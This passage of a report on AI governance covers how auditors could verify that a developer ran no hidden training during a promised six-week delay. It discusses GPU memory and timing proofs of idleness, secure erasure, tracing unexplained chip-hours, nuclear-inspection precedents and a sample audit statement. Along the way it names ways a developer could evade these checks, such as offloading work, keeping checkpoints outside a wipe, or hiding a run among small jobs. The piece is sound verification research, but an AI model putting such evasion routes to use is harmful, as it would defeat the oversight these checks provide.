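A chip that had cleared part of its memory for other work would have to repeat the slow calculation and would miss the deadline. The operator might instead keep part of the data on a disk. Reading the full 100 gigabytes from the chip's own memory takes about 0.03 seconds at the speeds given in the note, while fetching just 1 gigabyte from disk takes 0.1 seconds. If the response time depends mainly on reading memory, that delay would also make the chip miss the deadline. The note expresses less confidence about stopping the operator from giving some of the calculation to an ordinary processor.

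The note calls the protocol very brittle, warns that the document probably contains major errors, and leaves a test on a real H100 for future work. It adds that inspectors could simply turn the chips off or feel whether they are hot.

A related method, called a proof of secure erasure, clears a cluster at a chosen moment instead of monitoring it throughout. Here too, the operator must fill the memory with the checker's random numbers and read them back. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey wants this to take minutes instead of hours or days, and acknowledges that a small amount of memory may be impossible to wipe. A wipe at the start of a promised delay would remove a model already in training, unless the developer had a checkpoint on storage that the wipe did not cover.

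#### Filling the time

Another approach keeps the processors busy. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes giving a chip large matrix multiplications, which use its processors and memory heavily. According to the paper, the time they take on a local chip is highly reproducible, and the operator would struggle to match that speed with ordinary processors or a remote cloud. If the chip were also training a model, its answers should arrive late.

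The paper also uses verifiable delay functions, calculations that must be done one step at a time but whose result is quick to check. The chip repeatedly squares very large numbers and returns the results with proofs. Each squaring needs the previous result, so the operator can't finish sooner by dividing the work among many chips.

Proving idleness this way would waste a lot of electricity. Running calculations for the checker during all 17.28 million of the ledger's evidenced idle chip-hours would use about 25 GWh, assuming the chips and servers ran at full power. If nobody needs the chips for several weeks, switching them off would be cheaper and give better evidence.

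Inspectors can use ordinary meters and seals now. The timing tests have worked on individual chips, but the memory protocol in the research note is still theoretical. The guarantee processor does not yet exist in the form Petrie and colleagues want. For verification between states, the United Nations advisers report that expert estimates for this kind of hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

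### Following up an unexplained residual

The quarterly ledger has 15.12 million unexplained chip-hours, including 2.16 million that were supposedly idle but have no readings. A checker should work through the likely causes before treating any of these hours as suspicious.

1. Recheck the figures. The checker looks for wrong dates, double counting and conversion errors. Suppose 1,000 chips without readings went back to their supplier halfway through the quarter. Their 1.08 million chip-hours were never available, so the checker removes them from both capacity and the residual.
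2. Seek more records. Rack meters show that the other 1.08 million chip-hours without readings were idle. The owners of the largest unexplained jobs then produce code and results, which the checker compares with the network records. This accounts for another 9.72 million chip-hours and leaves 3.24 million.
3. Inspect the machines and storage. The checker looks for unlisted network links, and for checkpoints that don't belong to any logged run.
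4. Interview the engineers who ran the machines. Speaking to them separately makes it easier to notice differences between their accounts.
5. Report the remaining chip-hours, the largest run they could have supported, and any evidence that the developer could not or would not provide.

The developer has to preserve its records until the checker finishes. Schedulers and monitoring systems often delete old data automatically, so a checker who starts months later may have nothing left to examine.

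If the inspections and interviews explain nothing more, 1.5 per cent of capacity remains unexplained. At an MFU of 40 per cent, that capacity could have supported about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the official training of DeepSeek-V3 used. The checker has shown only that there was enough unexplained chip time for a hidden run, and should not report that one took place.

An alarm from even a reliable check is usually weak evidence if hidden runs are rare. Suppose one quarterly account in 100 omits a run, and the check detects 95 per cent of these omissions but also gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of complete accounts. Only about 16 per cent of alarms would come from a hidden run. A checkpoint with no log entry, or days of training traffic between machines listed as idle, would be much stronger evidence.

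Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make a developer's refusal to give access a violation in itself, and that verifiers could presume the refusal conceals a more serious violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That would give the developer a reason to cooperate, but the report should still distinguish refusal from evidence of training.

### How Iraq changed nuclear inspections

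Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that a declaration can be correct without being complete. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and in 1991 they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium and develop a nuclear weapon.

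Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site the inspectors already visited, but in buildings they did not inspect. The declared material was where Iraq said it was. The inspectors had mostly been checking whether declarations were correct, although the IAEA's agreements also gave it a basis for asking whether they were complete.

In 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency could request special inspections at undeclared places. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 goes further and requires a state that adopts it to describe every building on its nuclear sites and report related activities, such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take samples to look for traces of undeclared material. The equivalent for compute would be access to both a listed cluster and the buildings next to it.

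After South Africa joined the treaty in 1991, inspectors had to establish whether it had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had made over many years, an early test of completeness. They compared its inventory with old operating records from its enrichment plants, and eventually found that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plants could have produced. They could do this only because South Africa had kept the records and gave them access. A compute checker makes a similar comparison between a developer's training log and its computing capacity.

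The IAEA's annual conclusions now reflect how much it was able to check. For a state with a standard comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol, it normally concludes only that the *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For a state that also has the protocol, it can conclude that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, once it has finished its evaluation and found no indication of undeclared material or activities. The broader conclusion is still a judgement based on the evidence the agency has.

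Iraq also shows how an unexplained residual can mislead. In 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons without keeping complete records, and UN inspectors could never make the totals match. In February 2003 the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. He warned members not to assume it existed, but said he could not rule it out. A US-led search after the invasion that year found no stockpiles.

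### How much access is too much

Concluding that nothing else ran requires more access than checking one declared run, because the checker needs some evidence about every job, including those unrelated to the rule.

Governments faced this problem when they negotiated a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. On-site inspections could help, but inspectors might also see other secrets. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

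According to the article, the same conflict is likely over AI, and better technology could make it worse. A series of reports on total chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its machines are. A rival could store the reports and learn more from them later with better AI. If the checker collects less information, opponents of an agreement can use the added uncertainty to demand further inspections. There may be no amount of access that satisfies both sides.

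Confidential checks partly address this objection. The guarantee processors proposed by Petrie and colleagues could combine detailed receipts into a statement that a model used less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure. Both this design and Cankaya's on-site checks would help meet a condition in the War on the Rocks article, that the inspected party should be able to confirm what the other side collected and kept. But according to the article, it is unproven that such a separation would hold up against a hostile state. The United Nations advisers also doubt that the confidential computing features in current chips are secure against every government.

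Embedded evaluators could settle many questions without sending data outside the company, since they could read planning documents and talk to staff. Their value depends on whether the company can restrict what they see. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* reports that Amodei also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. A legal mandate could give evaluators a stronger position than the company's invitation, if it covered compute records as well as the models.

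Whistleblowing requires even less routine access. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to implement, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are. If 30 employees knew about an unlogged run and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 79 per cent. A company could make that chance much lower by choosing only its most loyal staff for the run, so silence from employees is weak evidence that nothing happened.

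Setting thresholds in advance is the best way to answer endless demands for assurance, because it fixes how much uncertainty is acceptable. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes the ideal system as one that is very likely to catch any evasion large enough to matter, without making the facility less secure. Small jobs must still be counted, since a large run might be hidden among them, but a threshold can exempt them from detailed inspection.

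The objection that inspections are intrusive is strongest between rival states. A company's auditor can accept confidentiality duties and face penalties for breaking them, much as financial auditors do. That arrangement would not reassure a government that feared espionage, which might reasonably prefer a weaker conclusion to more inspections.

### What an auditor could sign about a six-week delay

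Suppose the developer in the example, with its 100,000 H100s, promised a six-week delay like Anthropic's. It had 100.8 million chip-hours in that time. Assume that the auditor followed up the residual as above and reduced it to 1.5 per cent, with the same measurement errors as in the quarterly ledger. The strongest statement the auditor could sign might read:

> We examined the developer's use of its 100,000 listed accelerators from 30 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. We compared the list with suppliers' deliveries, leases and our own inspections, and found no other accelerators available to the developer. We traced 98.5 per cent of the chip-hours to logged work or to idle time supported by evidence. We tested the quantities and labels of the logged work, and found no pre-training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. After allowing for error in our figures, we estimate that any unlogged training on the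 listed accelerators used less than 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Network records show no unlogged job that connected more than 1,000 accelerators. We found no indication that the developer began large-scale pre-training of its next model in this period. We express no opinion on its reasons for the delay or on when it would otherwise have begun.

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the second paragraph allows the small experiments that the developer never promised to stop. The auditor and the developer would have to agree on that limit before the period began, or the developer could later describe a larger run as an experiment.

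The 1.5 per cent residual and the possible errors add up to about 8.2 per cent of capacity, which gives the figure of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at an assumed MFU of 60 per cent. A run on 15,000 chips, the size of the developer's flagship run, could continue for about 23 days with that much compute. With the original 7 per cent residual, it could have continued for 38 of the 42 days.

The totals alone would therefore leave more than half of the promised delay in doubt. That matters because Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports that Amodei considers six weeks significant in an industry where leading US companies are often only a few months apart. A flagship run would normally connect thousands of chips, so the statement about network records reduces the doubt, especially if a cloud company operates the switches.

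An auditor of a company with a million H100s would have to rely even more on network records and inspections, because the same percentages would leave room for a run ten times as large.

The auditor would also have to include any restriction on access in the statement. Suppose the developer kept the auditor out of a secure cluster of 5,000 chips, which could have performed another 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the six weeks. The auditor would then have to raise the limit to about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and remove the claim about network records for those chips, even if the developer had a good security reason for the restriction.
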